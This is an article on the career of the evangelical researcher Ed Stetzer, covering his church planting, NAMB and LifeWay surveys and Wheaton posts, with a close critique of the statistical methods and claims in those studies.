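# Ed Stetzer: career as a church planter, survey researcher, editor and seminary dean

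## Training, church planting and the North American Mission Board, to 2007

Ed Stetzer (born 1966) is an American pastor, author and missiologist who has been dean of Talbot School of Theology, part of Biola University in California, since July 2023. Missiology is the academic study of how Christianity spreads and how churches work across cultures. Stetzer is an evangelical: a Protestant who stresses the Bible's authority, personal conversion, Christ's death as the means of salvation, and spreading the faith. He began by founding churches and went on to study them, mostly by survey. His main posts have been:

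- to 1998: founding pastor of churches in Buffalo, New York, and Erie, Pennsylvania
- 1998 to 2001: professor at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky, and director of its center for church planting
- 2001 to 2007: staff member of the North American Mission Board, latterly as senior director of its Center for Missional Research
- 2007 to 2016: head of LifeWay Research in Nashville
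- 2016 to 2023: professor at Wheaton College, Illinois, and executive director of its Billy Graham Center
- since 2023: dean of Talbot

Until 2016 Stetzer worked mostly inside the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its congregations govern themselves but pay jointly for national agencies. The North American Mission Board (NAMB) supports new churches in the United States and Canada, the International Mission Board works overseas, LifeWay Christian Resources publishes books and Bible-study material, and six seminaries train ministers. The SBC created NAMB in 1997 to take over the work of its Home Mission Board, which it dissolved.

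People and projects move easily between these agencies. In 2007, according to Baptist Press, the denomination's news service, LifeWay agreed to do research for both mission boards, and Stetzer moved from NAMB to direct it. The arrangement avoided duplicate work. It also meant that a researcher might spend years measuring his own employer's programs, as Stetzer did in both of his large studies at NAMB.

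### Degrees, churches and first posts

Wheaton College's *Ed Stetzer, Ph.D* lists five degrees: a bachelor's in natural sciences from Shorter University (1988), a Master of Divinity from Southern Seminary (1994), a master's in religion from Liberty University (1995), a Doctor of Ministry from Beeson Divinity School at Samford University (1998) and a doctorate in missions from Southern Seminary (2003). He earned most of them while working as a pastor. Allen's *Ed Stetzer leaving LifeWay for Wheaton College* (2016) adds that he earned the Master of Divinity through a school in Pittsburgh that Baptist conventions in the Northeast had set up to train ministers in their region.

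A church planter starts new congregations, called church plants. Stetzer was pastor of his New York plant while earning the first of his Southern Seminary degrees, and of his Pennsylvania plant while earning his Beeson doctorate. When Baptist Press announced his seminary appointment in 1998, it credited him with helping to start three of the largest and most successful Southern Baptist churches in the Northeast, but gave no attendance figures. He later started another church, in Cumming, Georgia.

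The 1998 appointment made him the first director under the Nehemiah Project, NAMB's plan for a church planting center at each SBC seminary. Biographies differ on when he joined NAMB. Baptist Press gave 1998 in its report of his move to LifeWay, while Toalston (2016), in *LifeWay's Ed Stetzer to join Wheaton College faculty*, dates his time on the staff from 2001. In SBC Life's *Nehemiah Project*, NAMB's president describes the center directors as NAMB missionaries on loan to the seminaries, which probably explains the difference. Stetzer would have held a NAMB appointment during his three years of teaching in Louisville and joined its headquarters afterwards. By 2004 he was directing the whole Nehemiah Project.

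NAMB's reason for the project was the failure rate of new churches. It told Baptist Press in 1998 that 10 to 30 percent of new Southern Baptist plants failed every year, and David Putman, who coordinated the project, blamed planters who were "ill-prepared for the task". In his doctoral research, Stetzer examined whether preparation made any difference.

### Did the Church Planting Process work?

The SBC prepared and supported planters through the Church Planting Process, a system that Home Mission Board staff had developed with the consultant Bob Logan. Planters had used it to varying degrees since 1996. In his 300-page dissertation, *The impact of the church planting process and other selected factors*, Stetzer (2003) sought to measure its effect on attendance. NAMB paid for the research, and Stetzer condensed the dissertation into a journal article, *Do Church Planting Systems Help Church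 Planters?* (2004).

Between 1999 and 2002 the survey went to every planter with NAMB funding, about 2,500 people. With repeat mailings, more than 6,000 forms were sent. Stetzer received answers from 601 planters, about 24 percent, in the United States, its territories and Canada. For each part of the system, he then compared average attendance over the first four years between churches whose planters had gone through it and churches whose planters had not.

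Assessment came first in the sequence. The psychologist Charles Ridley had devised a four-hour interview in which an assessor asks the candidate and spouse about past behavior, looking for 13 traits such as resilience, flexibility and an ability to relate to people outside the church. Assessed planters led churches about 20 percent larger on average than those of unassessed planters across the four years, with the widest gap, 27 percent, in year three. They also reported more conversions. But Stetzer could not compare candidates who passed with those who failed, because too few had failed. His figures therefore cannot show whether high scores predict larger churches, as they should in a screening test.

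Basic Training, or boot camp, was a four-day workshop at which the planter, spouse and mentor wrote a plan for the new church. Some early survey forms left out the question about it, so Stetzer followed up by telephone and got 304 answers in all. Two-thirds of these planters had attended. Their churches were no larger than the others in the first year. Stetzer's explanation was that ethnic-minority planters attended less often and tended to start with a bigger core group. The trained planters' churches were 6 percent larger than the others in year two, 30 percent in year three and 27 percent in year four.

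Mentoring was associated with the largest difference in church size. By year four, planters who met a mentor weekly led churches more than twice the size of those led by planters with no mentor. Planters who met weekly with a supervisor had a similar advantage. Those who joined church planter networks, where planters met for support and further training, had larger churches in the first two years, but by year four there was little difference. Stetzer suggested that the advantage faded because NAMB's materials covered only two years of meetings, and he called for more study.

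Stetzer acknowledged that respondents were more likely than other planters to speak English, to be literate and to think well of the denomination. They were also more likely to want to look good, since the survey came from the agency that funded them. He warned that following the system did not guarantee success, but concluded that church planting systems "do work".

The comparisons in the article do not support so firm a verdict. Nobody assigned planters to mentors or workshops at random, and the article reports no adjustment for factors that might have affected who entered a program, such as location, language, salary or the wealth of the sponsoring church. Stetzer partly concedes this about supervision, noting that weekly meetings may be a sign of a heavily involved sponsor. Such a sponsor probably also sends money and volunteers. The article refers readers to the dissertation for its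 measures and caveats, describes the results as statistically significant "in some cases", and names only one such case, the fourth-year attendance of trained planters who followed the "Purpose Driven" model. It gives averages but not medians, and a few very large churches can raise an average substantially. The survey does establish that planters with more support tended to have bigger churches, which nobody had shown on this scale before, but it does not prove that the support was the cause.

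### Books, and a research center

In 2003, the year of his dissertation, Stetzer published a handbook for planters, *Planting New Churches in a Postmodern Age*. In 2006 he revised it as *Planting Missional Churches* and published *Breaking the Missional Code* with David Putman. The new title followed a fashion among evangelicals for the word "missional". Stetzer explained in *God's Mission Has a Church* (Tabletalk, 2013) that a missional church "realizes it exists to join Jesus in God's mission", so its members act as missionaries where they live instead of only supporting missionaries elsewhere. In *Toward a Missional Convention*, he traces the term to at least 1907 and credits Francis DuBose, a professor at another SBC seminary, as the first missiologist to publish with it.

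NAMB meanwhile rebuilt its research department as the Center for Missional Research, with Stetzer as director. The old department had mainly kept records, but Stetzer told Baptist Press that the new center would also do research to make churches better at evangelism, church planting and sending missionaries. Its best-known product was a study of how long new churches last.

### The 2007 survival study

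Planters had long repeated that 80 percent of church plants fail, some of them adding that it happens in the first year. Stetzer and Bird (2008) reviewed the literature in *The State of Church Planting in the United States* and found no research behind the figure. NAMB's own 1998 estimate, that 10 to 30 percent of plants close each year, was too wide to help a mission agency much in deciding where to put its money. At those rates, between 24 and 66 percent of plants would be left after four years.

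Stetzer carried out the study with Phillip Connor, a research manager at the center, and 12 evangelical denominations and networks took part at first. *Church Plant Survivability and Health Study 2007* (Stetzer and Connor, 2007) describes a sample of 2,266 plants that had received church planting money at some time from 2000 through 2005. From September 2006 to January 2007, more than 25 interviewers, mainly seminary students, telephoned planters in English, Korean and Spanish. They completed 500 interviews, a response rate of 22 percent. The researchers were able to find out whether a church still existed for 2,080 plants, or 92 percent of the sample. Besides the 500 covered by interviews, they checked 444 through short calls or information from the denomination, and the rest through internet searches.

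Of these plants, 99 percent survived the first year, 92 percent the second, 81 percent the third and 68 percent the fourth, according to Baptist Press' *Baptisms reflect healthy new churches*. Richard Harris, the NAMB vice president who had the idea for the study, called this an "official benchmark". The tracing is the best part of the study. Closed churches are harder to trace than open ones, so the 186 plants that dropped out of the sample probably include a disproportionate number of failures. Even if all 186 had closed, the four-year survival rate would fall only from 68 percent to about 62 percent. The claim that 80 percent fail within four years is therefore wrong by a wide margin for churches of this kind.

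The sample contained only funded plants, so a group that began in a living room without a denomination's money and folded within months could not have been selected. The four-year figure is also based on fewer churches than the total, because a plant begun in 2004 or 2005 could not have reached its fourth anniversary when the calls ended.

The closure rate was still rising in year four. Among churches open at the start of each year, about 1 percent closed in the first year, 7 percent in the second, 12 percent in the third and 16 percent in the fourth. A NAMB-funded planter in upstate New York discussed this rise in a June 2007 blog post, *CMR's Church Plant Survivability Report*. His support was $1,500 a month in the first year, $1,300 in the second and $900 in the third, and then stopped. He thought this explained the steeper losses in year four, and he expected failures to keep rising until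 they reached 70 or 80 percent between years seven and ten. His only evidence was the 20 or so plants he had watched in his own region. By contrast, the Missouri Baptists' director of church planting claimed that about 80 percent of plants there survived six years and beyond, as Palmeri (2007) reported in *Church plants must clear second-year hurdle*. The national study stopped at year four, so it could not settle the disagreement.

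The other half of the study looked for what successful plants had in common, and its evidence is weaker. Stetzer and Connor tested more than 100 factors against attendance, baptisms and survival, and counted a factor as significant when its p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the factor makes no difference. If 100 factors made no difference, about five would still pass for each outcome by chance. In the pooled sample, 16 factors passed for attendance, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the method doesn't show which ones it does explain. They also ran the search separately for seven denominations or networks, one with only 34 interviews, and each extra search adds more chance results.

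Cause and effect may also be reversed in some of these associations. Southern Baptist plants that held a class for new members and started a daughter church within three years had more than double the attendance of plants that did neither. Stetzer and Connor treat the daughter church as a source of strength, but a congregation of 150 can spare people for a new church far more easily than a congregation of 40.

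The results only partly match Stetzer's dissertation, in which he had found that assessed planters led larger churches. In 2007 assessment was significant for attendance in the Presbyterian Church in America, which joined in a second round of calls, and in the pooled sample, but not among the 255 Southern Baptist planters interviewed. Among the Southern Baptists, training before the plant began and monthly meetings with a mentor or supervisor were not significant either. The Church Planting Process may still have helped. Every state convention was using the assessment by then, so there may have been few unassessed planters for comparison, and the largest gaps in the dissertation were for weekly meetings, not monthly ones. Still, Stetzer's failure to reproduce his main findings in a second survey of the same denomination weakens them.

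### What "over 400 percent" meant

Stetzer and Bird list four factors associated with church survival, the first of which was the most widely repeated. They report that the chance of survival increases "by over 400 percent" when the planter has realistic expectations. The underlying percentages appear in *Which new churches survive?*, a blog post by a reader who had received a copy of the report. Of the churches whose planters said their expectations had been met, 87 percent survived, compared with 61 percent of those whose planters said they had not.

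Those two percentages make survival about 43 percent higher. The larger number seems to come from odds, which are the churches that survived divided by those that closed. At 87 percent the odds are 87 to 13, or about 6.7, and at 61 percent they are 61 to 39, or about 1.6. The ratio of the two is about 4.3. Calling this a chance "over 400 percent" higher is wrong in two ways, because odds are not chances and a number 4.3 times as large is only 330 percent higher. The same arithmetic can be done for all four factors.

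| Factor | Survival with it | Survival without it | Ratio of survival rates | Odds ratio | Increase as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations met | 87% | 61% | 1.4 | 4.3 | over 400% |
| Leadership training for members | 79% | 59% | 1.3 | 2.6 | over 250% |
| Monthly meeting with other planters | 83% | 67% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 135% |
| Plan for financial self-sufficiency | 81% | 68% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 178% |

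The first two reported increases match the odds ratios, but the last two do not, possibly because they come from a regression that adjusted for the share of evangelicals in the community. Survival was less than one and a half times as high in every case.

The answers about expectations are also hard to interpret, because interviewers asked planters, some of whose churches had already closed, whether events had matched their hopes. A planter whose church has closed will usually say no, whatever he expected at the start, so his answer may be a result of the failure rather than a clue to its cause. Stetzer and Connor's tables list expectations that were "realized", but Stetzer and Bird write of "realistic" ones. Whether hopes were met doesn't show whether they were realistic, since even a planter with modest hopes can be unlucky. Readers took away the advice to start with sober expectations,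 but supporting it would require a survey that asks planters what they expect before they begin.

### The 2007 rate beside NAMB's recent ones

NAMB now gives much higher survival rates. Its undated article *How long do church plants survive?* puts the four-year survival rate at more than 86 percent and mentions increased spending on assessment, coaching and training. NAMB's president, Kevin Ezell, told its trustees in May 2026 that the rate was "right at 90%", according to NAMB's *NAMB trustees celebrate progress, elect new officers at Alpharetta meeting*.

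Some of the large apparent improvement over 68 percent may come from differences in what the two rates measure. The 2007 figure pools a dozen denominations and networks, while NAMB's covers only Southern Baptist plants. Since 2010, NAMB has also counted a new plant only if it has a planter's name, an address and an SBC identification number, which may exclude some of the flimsiest starts. The length of funding probably matters more. Ezell explained in Baptist Standard's *Ezell explains vision behind NAMB church planting* that support typically ran for three years before 2010 and now runs for four, sometimes five. Plants in 2007 had therefore often lost their funding by the fourth year, when plants today are usually still funded. Ezell described the new rate to trustees as survival "while the funding is going".

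Results for the plants of 2010, the first counted under the new rules, suggest that little had changed by then. Ezell reported in The Pathway (2014), the Missouri Baptists' newspaper, that 856 of 943 (91 percent) were still operating after two years and 757 (80 percent) after three. Stetzer and Connor had found 92 and 81 percent at the same ages. Whatever raised the later figures came afterwards, and the published numbers do not show how much was due to better preparation and how much to an extra year of pay. Lifeway Research's (2015) survey of planters cannot settle this because it analyzed only plants that still existed. Survival rates from a year or two after funding ends would be more revealing, but NAMB releases none beyond year four.

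## LifeWay Research, 2007 to 2016

At LifeWay, Stetzer expanded his research from new churches to pastors, churchgoers and the American public. Thom Rainer, LifeWay's president, had launched LifeWay Research in February 2006 and wanted it to become the leading Christian research organization in the world, according to Baptist Press. It planned to release eight studies a year. Stetzer became its director on June 1, 2007. The blog post *Reasons Why I Love Us* (2007) had relayed the announcement in April. He was still at NAMB in May, when a bulletin there listed him as senior director.

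LifeWay has never received money from the Cooperative Program, the SBC's common budget. It funds itself by selling Bibles, books, music and church literature, according to Lifeway's support pages. Outside partners sponsored some of the research. Stetzer was also missiologist in residence, and his job grew over the years. Lifeway's *About Ed Stetzer*, a profile dated 2007 but covering a later period, describes him as head of a division that combined research, corporate communications and ministry development, so he oversaw both the surveys and the company's publicity.

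Stetzer was also executive editor of The Gospel Project, a LifeWay Bible-study curriculum. LifeWay's book imprint published three of his books that turned research into advice for pastors: *Comeback Churches* (2007), *Lost and Found* (2009), on young adults outside the church, and *Transformational Church* (2010), written with Rainer. *Comeback Churches* explains, according to its subtitle, how 300 churches "turned around", but a sample of recovered churches cannot by itself show whether churches that kept declining had tried the same things. Stetzer also started a church in Tennessee in 2011. He left LifeWay in the summer of 2016, and his longtime colleague Scott McConnell succeeded him.

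### How the polls worked

For a poll of pastors, LifeWay began with a list of all Protestant churches. It divided the list into groups and drew churches at random from each, a method called stratified random sampling. Interviewers telephoned the churches and spoke only to the senior pastor, minister or priest. Quotas for church size controlled the mix of small and large congregations. After about 1,000 interviews, LifeWay weighted the answers by region. For example, if Southern churches made up 50 percent of the interviews but 45 percent of the list, each Southern answer would count as 0.9 of an answer. Lifeway Research's *A Survey of American Protestant Pastors* (2026) describes much the same procedure, but with weights for church size as well as region.

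LifeWay polled the general public by telephone and online. For telephone polls, a computer dialed random numbers, and in 2015 half the completed interviews were on landlines and half on cell phones. LifeWay then applied quotas and slight weights for gender, region, age, ethnicity, education and religious preference. For online polls, it used a standing panel of people who had agreed to answer surveys and screened them for the group it wanted to study.

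LifeWay usually published a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points for the full sample, which covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The method notes for its 2008, 2015 and 2016 telephone polls give no response rate, so readers cannot judge how many people refused or whether they differed from those who answered. Stetzer's two big NAMB studies had published their response rates.

In December 2008, LifeWay Research surveyed 1,004 pastors by phone about their churches' support for church planting, calling each number up to six times. Stetzer did not announce the findings until 2010, at Exponential, a church planting conference in Orlando. LifeWay Research reported that 28 percent of churches had helped start a congregation in some way in the previous year. Stetzer complained that only 12 percent of those churches, or about 3 percent of all churches, had taken primary responsibility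 for a new congregation.

### Young adults who stopped going to church

One of the first studies Stetzer presented was mostly complete when he arrived. In April and May 2007, LifeWay surveyed 1,023 online panel members aged 18 to 30 who had attended a Protestant church at least twice a month for at least a year during high school. LifeWay Research's *Church Dropouts* (2007) reported that 70 percent of those aged 23 to 30 had stopped attending regularly for at least a year between the ages of 18 and 22. Stetzer called this "sobering news".

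The definition of a dropout is broad enough to include somebody who went from attending church twice a month to once a month for a year. Of the dropouts, 35 percent were again attending at least twice a month. Grossman (2007), in *Young Protestants drop out*, reported for USA Today that 34 percent had not returned even sporadically, which is about a quarter of the young people who had once attended regularly. Grossman applied the 70 percent dropout rate to everyone aged 18 to 30, but the rate for that group was 65 percent.

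Even for the older group, the 70 percent figure is hard to reproduce. Among 23- to 30-year-olds, the report lists 477 dropouts and 255 people who stayed, which makes the dropout rate 65 percent. Weighting might explain the gap, but the method page doesn't mention any.

LifeWay asked dropouts why they had left church, letting them choose as many of 45 reasons as they liked. Ninety-seven percent chose at least one of 19 changes in their lives, 58 percent at least one of 14 complaints about the church or pastor, and 52 percent at least one of 12 reasons related to religious, ethical or political beliefs. People were more likely to find a reason that applied to them in the longer list of life changes, so these totals exaggerate the importance of circumstances. The percentages for individual reasons were much closer. Twenty-seven percent wanted a break from church, 26 percent found members judgmental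 or hypocritical, and 25 percent moved to college and stopped going. Only 7 percent had stopped believing in God.

Attendance had also begun to fall before the usual college age. The share attending twice a month fell from 68 percent at 16 to 58 percent at 17, 44 percent at 18 and 31 percent at 19. Because the survey covered a single generation, it could not show whether dropping out had become more common.

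### The 2015 National Church Planting Study

Near the end of his time at LifeWay, Stetzer returned to studying church planting. Seventeen denominations and networks, including NAMB, sponsored a survey of their planters. LifeWay invited the planters by email, telephone and postcard to answer online between May and August 2015. The analysis covers 843 churches that had started since 2008 and still existed. Christianity Today's *Church Planting 2015* (2015) reports that, by the planters' account, 42 percent of worshipers had been unchurched, meaning they had not attended any church, and 43 percent had switched from another church. The article does not give exact criteria for "unchurched" or say where the other 15 percent came from.

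Stetzer said that church plants were "light years ahead of the average church" in winning converts. He may be right, but the article gives no comparable figure for established churches. The figures came from planters, who may not know the religious history of everyone who attends and who, as in Stetzer's dissertation survey, were reporting to their own sponsors. Even by the planters' count, the new churches drew about as many people from other congregations as from outside the church.

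LifeWay's analysis of what makes a plant succeed was more careful than the 2007 survival study's because it controlled for denomination, state, the characteristics of the planter and the makeup of the church. Plants that met in schools had higher attendance and more first-time commitments to Christ, and were more likely to become self-supporting. Adequate pay and health insurance for the planter were associated with higher attendance and financial independence, while plants that held sports leagues, social gatherings and children's events tended to attract more unchurched people. Cause and effect may again be reversed, since a large congregation can afford to pay its pastor better. The study also left out closed churches, so it cannot show which practices keep a plant open.

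Alongside the study, LifeWay released an estimate that more than 4,000 Protestant churches opened in the United States in 2014 and 3,700 closed. It based the estimate on unofficial reports from 34 denominations, which account for 55 percent of Protestant churches, and assumed that the remaining 45 percent, including nondenominational churches, followed the same pattern.

The gain of about 300 churches is roughly one for every thousand Protestant churches in the country, and it depends heavily on that assumption. If closures were spread in proportion, about 1,700 of the 3,700 were in the part for which LifeWay had no reports. If closures there were actually 18 percent higher than that, there would be no gain. The estimate is good evidence that the numbers of openings and closures were close, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that there were more openings.

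### Who counts as an evangelical?

Pollsters usually identify evangelicals by asking whether people use the label or which denomination they belong to, and the two methods give different totals. In 2015 LifeWay Research and the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an umbrella body for denominations and ministries, published a third method based on belief. With advice from sociologists, theologians and church leaders, LifeWay tested 17 questions and cut them to four. Under this definition, a person has evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agree with all four statements. Lifeway Research (2015) tested the statements in a telephone poll of 1,000 Americans that September.

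| Statement, in short | Strongly agree |
|---|---|
| The Bible is my highest authority | 52% |
| It is very important that I encourage non-Christians to trust Christ | 49% |
| Christ's death is the only sacrifice that removes the penalty of my sin | 58% |
| Only those who trust in Christ alone receive eternal salvation | 48% |
| All four | 30% |

If the four answers were unrelated, only about 7 percent of people would strongly agree with all of them (0.52 × 0.49 × 0.58 × 0.48). The actual figure was 30 percent, which supports Stetzer's argument that the statements measure a single package of belief. But some of the overlap probably comes from the wording. Strong agreement is the qualifying answer to all four statements, so a respondent who tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out will qualify. That may help explain a result Stetzer called "fascinating": about 4 percent of Americans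 qualified without naming Christianity as their religious preference.

The cutoff also involved some judgment. Stetzer told Lifeway (2015) that so many people affirm evangelical beliefs that a researcher can end up with "an unrealistic percentage". Requiring strong agreement avoids this, but it also means that prior expectations about the group's size helped shape the measure. He defended letting the NAE choose the beliefs by arguing that evangelicals are best placed to define themselves.

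Only 59 percent of Protestants who called themselves evangelicals met the test. Among African Americans who met it, 25 percent called themselves evangelical, compared with 62 percent of whites and 79 percent of Hispanics. A poll that relies on the label will miss most Black Christians with these beliefs.

### Are only nominal Christians leaving?

Stetzer's most widely heard argument in these years was about religious decline. In 2012 he responded to news of decline by writing that only cultural Christianity was dying and that he was "glad to see it go". He made the case more fully after the Pew Research Center reported in May 2015 that the share of Americans who called themselves Christian had dropped from 78 percent in 2007 to about 70 percent in 2014.

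In *No, American Christianity is not dead*, Stetzer (2015) divided Christians into three groups. Cultural Christians use the name because of family or background. Congregational Christians have some tie to a church but rarely attend. Convictional Christians attend regularly and order their lives around their faith. He estimated that this last group made up about 25 percent of the population. The first two groups are nominal, or Christian in name only, and he said they were starting to tell pollsters they had no religion. "The nominals are becoming the nones," he wrote in *How are Christians to understand the data from the newest Pew study*, "and the convictional are remaining committed."

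His main evidence came from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Over about 40 years, the share of Americans regularly attending a Protestant church had fallen only from 23 to 20 percent, a much slower decline than the eight points that Christian identification had lost in seven years. Within that total, regular attenders at mainline churches, the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations, fell from 9 percent of the population in 1972 to 4 percent in 2014, while evangelical attenders rose from 8 to 13 percent. By Stetzer's own test of attendance, those mainline churchgoers had been convictional Christians. He conceded the mainline decline in passing, writing that the sky was not falling "unless you are a mainline Protestant".

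The surveys also sampled different people each time. They measured the size of each group but not who moved between groups, so the share of committed Christians could stay stable even if many drifted away and others replaced them.

The fall in Christian identification slowed, though Stetzer had expected it to accelerate. Stanley (2025), in *Survey shows U.S. Christian population leveling off after declining for years*, reported that 62 percent of adults called themselves Christian in Pew's next Religious Landscape Study, from 2023 and 2024. The share had dropped another eight points, but over nine or ten years instead of seven. Religion Unplugged's *U.S. Religious Decline Stalls, But No Revival Detected Among Young People* (2025) reported that Pew still found little change since about 2020.

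Nominal Christians have also been slower to give up the name than Stetzer expected. Pew found that 33 percent of adults attended services at least monthly, according to its summary in Hinduism Today's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Levels Off* (2025). Even if all of them were Christian, nearly half of the 62 percent who identify as Christian would attend less than monthly. Pew also found younger adults far less religious than older ones and warned of further decline. This suggests a different mechanism from Stetzer's, in which the population becomes less religious as older people die and younger ones replace them, even if nobody changes their mind. Committed believers would then decline in number along with nominal ones.

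Sociologists have argued over whether that is already happening. Schnabel and Bock (2017) came close to Stetzer's position. They found that intense religion, measured by strong affiliation, very frequent practice, literal belief in the Bible and evangelicalism, was holding steady while moderate religion declined. Voas and Chaves (2018), in *Even Intense Religiosity Is Declining in the United States*, called that conclusion "simply false" and said the pair had paid too little attention to generational differences. Schnabel and Bock (2018), in *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States*, agreed that average religiosity was falling but replied that the intense share was stable after allowing for an unusual rise during Ronald Reagan's presidency. Chaves told The Christian Century that the intense group was shrinking, "if very slowly".

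Both sides agree that less committed Americans account for much of the change, so the dispute is narrower than the language suggests. Stetzer had good evidence for that point, but less for telling readers that the committed were holding steady, since his own figures showed regular Protestant attendance down by about an eighth.

### The private prayer language survey

LifeWay released a far more contentious poll on the day Stetzer became director. Some Christians pray alone in sounds they do not understand, which they regard as a form of speaking in tongues, a gift described in the New Testament. Others, known as cessationists, believe the gift ended with the apostles. In November 2005 the SBC's International Mission Board had decided to reject new missionaries who prayed this way, although its president, Jerry Rankin, did so. A position paper defended the policy as reflecting "the practice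 and expectations of the vast majority of Southern Baptists".

In April and May 2007, LifeWay's interviewers asked 405 Southern Baptist pastors whether they believed that the Holy Spirit gives some people a "special language" for private prayer. Baptist Press' *Half of SBC pastors believe in private prayer language* reports that 50 percent said yes, 43 percent said no, and 7 percent did not know. Opponents of the policy seized on the result. Wade Burleson, an Oklahoma pastor and mission board trustee, told The Washington Times (2007) that the survey showed "a majority" believed in a private prayer language. Half is not a majority, however, and in a sample of 405 the seven-point lead of yes over no could easily be due to chance.

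Malcolm Yarnell, a theologian at Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary, attacked the survey the same day. His seminary's trustees also refused to hire people who prayed in tongues, so he was defending his employer's policy as well as a standard of research. Yarnell (2007) argued in *Dr. Malcolm Yarnell's Response to Lifeway PPL Report* that "gift" and "special language" were so vague that even he could have answered yes. He also objected that a question about the meaning of "tongues" in the New Testament left out the view in dispute, that the word can mean unintelligible speech for private use. He complained that LifeWay had combined two surveys in one report and released it less than two weeks before the SBC's annual meeting was due to take up the subject.

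His complaint about the missing answer is sound. His complaint about vague wording is weaker, because the interviewers then explained that some people call this a private prayer language or the "private use of tongues", and few Baptist pastors in 2007 would have misunderstood those terms. Combining the surveys did not affect the 50 percent figure either, because the second survey covered seminary graduates, whose answers LifeWay reported separately.

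The poll's main limitation was that it did not ask pastors whether they prayed this way themselves. Less than 6 percent of the seminary graduates said they did. Good Faith Media reported that Stetzer doubted large numbers of pastors prayed this way and suggested that many had instead grown more accepting of Christians from other traditions. If so, the mission board could still have been right about what most Southern Baptists practiced, though the poll undercut its claim about what they expected of others. Stetzer's description of the finding as "significant openness" fits the data better than the claims of either camp.

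A year later Stetzer raised an objection much like Yarnell's to a Pew Forum survey. Respondents were asked whether people of other religions could be saved, and many evangelicals said yes. Stetzer accepted that Pew had reported the answers correctly but denied that they gave an accurate picture of evangelicals, according to Pastors Today's *Ed Stetzer and LifeWay Research Say Pew Research Got it Wrong* (2008). The post also quotes the columnist Terry Mattingly's explanation that a Baptist might take "religion" to mean "Baptist" and so think of Methodists when asked about other religions.

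### The estimate of 400 resignations

In August 2015 hackers published customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. In *'My Pastor Is on the Ashley Madison List'*, Stetzer (2015) estimated that "at least 400 church leaders" would resign that Sunday, counting pastors, elders, staff and deacons in the United States and Canada. He said the number came from conversations with leaders of several denominations. He warned that some people on the list had not signed themselves up and that a name on it did not prove adultery.

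The number spread quickly, and some people who repeated it said "pastors" instead of "church leaders". That Sunday, the blogger Captain Cassidy (2015), in *It's Sunday. Do Christians Know Where Their Pastor Is?*, searched for news of resignations over the leak and found none. A few hours of searching could not have settled whether anyone had resigned, since a deacon can step down without anyone outside the church hearing of it. On the Christian forum SharperIron, one commenter asked whether the figure was just Stetzer's gut feeling, while another defended him as good with numbers and pointed out that he had consulted denominational leaders.

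The estimate was not absurd, since the United States alone has about 300,000 Protestant churches and 400 resignations would mean one leader for every 750 of them. But Stetzer did not say which denominations he had spoken to, how many cases each had reported or how he had used their accounts to reach a total, so neither his critics nor his defenders could check the estimate.

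## Wheaton College and religious journalism, 2016 to 2023

On May 16, 2016, Wheaton College announced that Stetzer would join its faculty on July 1. Wheaton is a nondenominational evangelical liberal arts college near Chicago, and its most famous graduate is the evangelist Billy Graham. Stetzer had worked for Southern Baptist institutions for 18 years. He explained that his work had outgrown his employer's, noting that he had joined the board of the National Association of Evangelicals and hosted a national discussion of race and a summit on refugees. "Yet, I work at a publisher and retail store chain," he wrote.

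Stetzer kept his ties with LifeWay after moving to Wheaton. Toalston (2016), in *Ed Stetzer to join Wheaton College faculty*, quoted LifeWay's president as grateful for "a continued consulting relationship", and Allen reported that Stetzer would continue editing The Gospel Project and working with the research team. According to The Christian Post's *LifeWay and Wheaton's Billy Graham Center Embark on 1-Year Mission*, the two institutions had already begun a one-year partnership that made Stetzer a senior fellow at the Center while he still ran LifeWay Research.

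### What the Wheaton posts involved

Stetzer held a new professorship, the Billy Graham Distinguished Endowed Chair for Church, Mission, and Evangelism, which included running the Billy Graham Center. The Center trains people in evangelism, studies how churches evangelize and brings church leaders together. An interim director had run it for three years, according to OMSC's *Appointed. Ed Stetzer*. Stetzer's early plans included an evangelism conference called Amplify and meetings on starting rural churches.

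Wheaton College's *Dr. Ed Stetzer Named To New Billy Graham Chair* (2016) lists two further duties, chairing the graduate program in evangelism and leadership and serving as publisher of *Evangelical Missions Quarterly*, a journal about missionary work. By April 2020 he was also dean of the graduate school's School of Mission, Ministry and Leadership, which put him in charge of a group of degree programs.

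In an announcement reprinted by Fea (2023) in *Ed Stetzer leaves Wheaton College for Talbot School of Theology*, Biola, which had just hired Stetzer, credited him with higher enrollment in Wheaton's ministry program, eight new institutes and millions of dollars in grants. The announcement gives no enrollment figures and does not name the institutes or the donors.

Stetzer was also interim pastor of Moody Church in Chicago from 2016 to 2020. While at Wheaton, he became North American regional director of the Lausanne Movement, an international network for evangelism that grew out of a congress Billy Graham convened in 1974.

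### Why evangelicals voted for Trump

Exit polls in 2016 showed that 81 percent of white evangelical voters voted for Donald Trump. Stetzer thought commentators were reading too much into the number, and the Center paid LifeWay Research to investigate. *Evangelical and Non-evangelical Voting and Views of Politics in America* describes the resulting online survey of 3,000 Americans, conducted from May 9 to 16, 2018. Of these, 1,814 called themselves evangelical or born-again, and 1,064 met LifeWay's four-statement test of evangelical belief, introduced in 2015. These groups overlapped by 878 people, and 1,000 respondents belonged to neither.

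Stetzer and Andrew MacDonald, associate director of the Center's research institute, presented the results in *Why Evangelicals Voted Trump* (Christianity Today, 2018). Most of their figures cover the 1,064 evangelicals by belief, regardless of race or which candidate they supported. LifeWay asked these respondents what influenced their vote and which factor mattered most.

| Factor in the 2016 vote | Most important | One of the influences |
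|---|---|---|
| Improving the economy | 17% | 62% |
| Healthcare | 11% | 55% |
| Immigration | 10% | 49% |
| National security | 9% | 51% |
| Religious liberty | 8% | 45% |
| Supreme Court | 7% | about a third |
| Personal character | 7% | about a third |
| Abortion | 5% | about a third |

Stetzer and MacDonald concluded that the 81 percent was "not primarily about abortion or the Supreme Court" and that Republican issues had counted for more than pro-life ones. But that ranking depends on how the list divides the issues. Many conservative Christians cared about the Supreme Court because it could overturn the constitutional right to abortion, and they expected the same judges to protect religious liberty. Abortion, the Supreme Court and religious liberty were together the top concern of 20 percent, more than chose the economy.

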